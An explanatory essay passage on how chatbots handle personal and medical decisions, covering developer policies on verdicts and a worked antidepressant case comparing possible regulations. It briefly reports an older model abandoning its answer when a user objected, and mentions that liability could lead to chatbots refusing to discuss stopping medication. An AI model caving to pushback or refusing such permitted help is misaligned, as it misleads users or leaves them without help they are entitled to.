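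Some developers try to have their chatbots help with personal decisions without giving a verdict. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not tell someone whether to break up with their boyfriend, but should ask questions and help them weigh the arguments. Anthropic doesn't rule out verdicts, but it doesn't want Claude to give overconfident ones after hearing only one side.

Anthropic describes how two models answered a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, which the user could check by rereading what they had written. In another case, a newer model declined to estimate a user's intelligence from their writing because it didn't have enough information.

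Withholding a verdict suits decisions that depend on what the user wants, and it avoids a confident answer based on an incomplete account. But a chatbot can still steer people through its choice of questions. Asking "What would you miss about him?" and asking "How long have you felt this way?" may lead to different decisions. Withholding a verdict can also be wrong when one answer is clearly better. Someone whose partner has threatened to kill them needs to hear that they are in danger and where to get help, and a list of pros and cons could delay them.

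### Asking whether to stop a medicine

Suppose a woman has taken an antidepressant for two years, feels well and asks a general chatbot whether she can stop. She can check part of the answer against the leaflet in the packet, which will probably warn her not to stop suddenly, but she can't check whether she still needs the medicine. If she stops and becomes depressed six months later, she won't know whether she would have become depressed anyway.

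Each kind of rule would change something different:

| Rule | What would change for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI therapy | Probably nothing, unless she used an app built for mental health | She may get the same advice from a less specialised chatbot |
| Ban on posing as a professional | The chatbot could not call itself a psychiatrist | The advice could be just as bad |
| Compulsory label | A notice would tell her that she was talking to an AI | She probably knows that |
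| Age limit | Nothing, because she is an adult | Adults can be vulnerable too |
| Medical approval | An approved product could adjust her dose within her doctor's limits | She needs a doctor first |
| Liability | The developer would have more reason to warn her about stopping suddenly | The developer might make the chatbot refuse to discuss it |
| Staged review | A doctor would check the answer before she acted on it | She would have to wait, and someone would have to pay the doctor |

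A good answer would tell her not to stop the medicine suddenly, ask why she wants to stop, and suggest that she talk to whoever prescribed it. If she had no doctor, it could add that a pharmacist may be able to explain how people usually reduce the dose. None of these rules requires the chatbot to give that answer, though liability would encourage it and a reviewing doctor could insist on it.

If she asked about blood pressure tablets instead, the laws on AI therapy would not apply, even though stopping some of those tablets suddenly is also dangerous and she would be no better able to judge the advice. These laws restrict advice according to its subject and how companies present their products, so they leave out much of the advice that users can't check.
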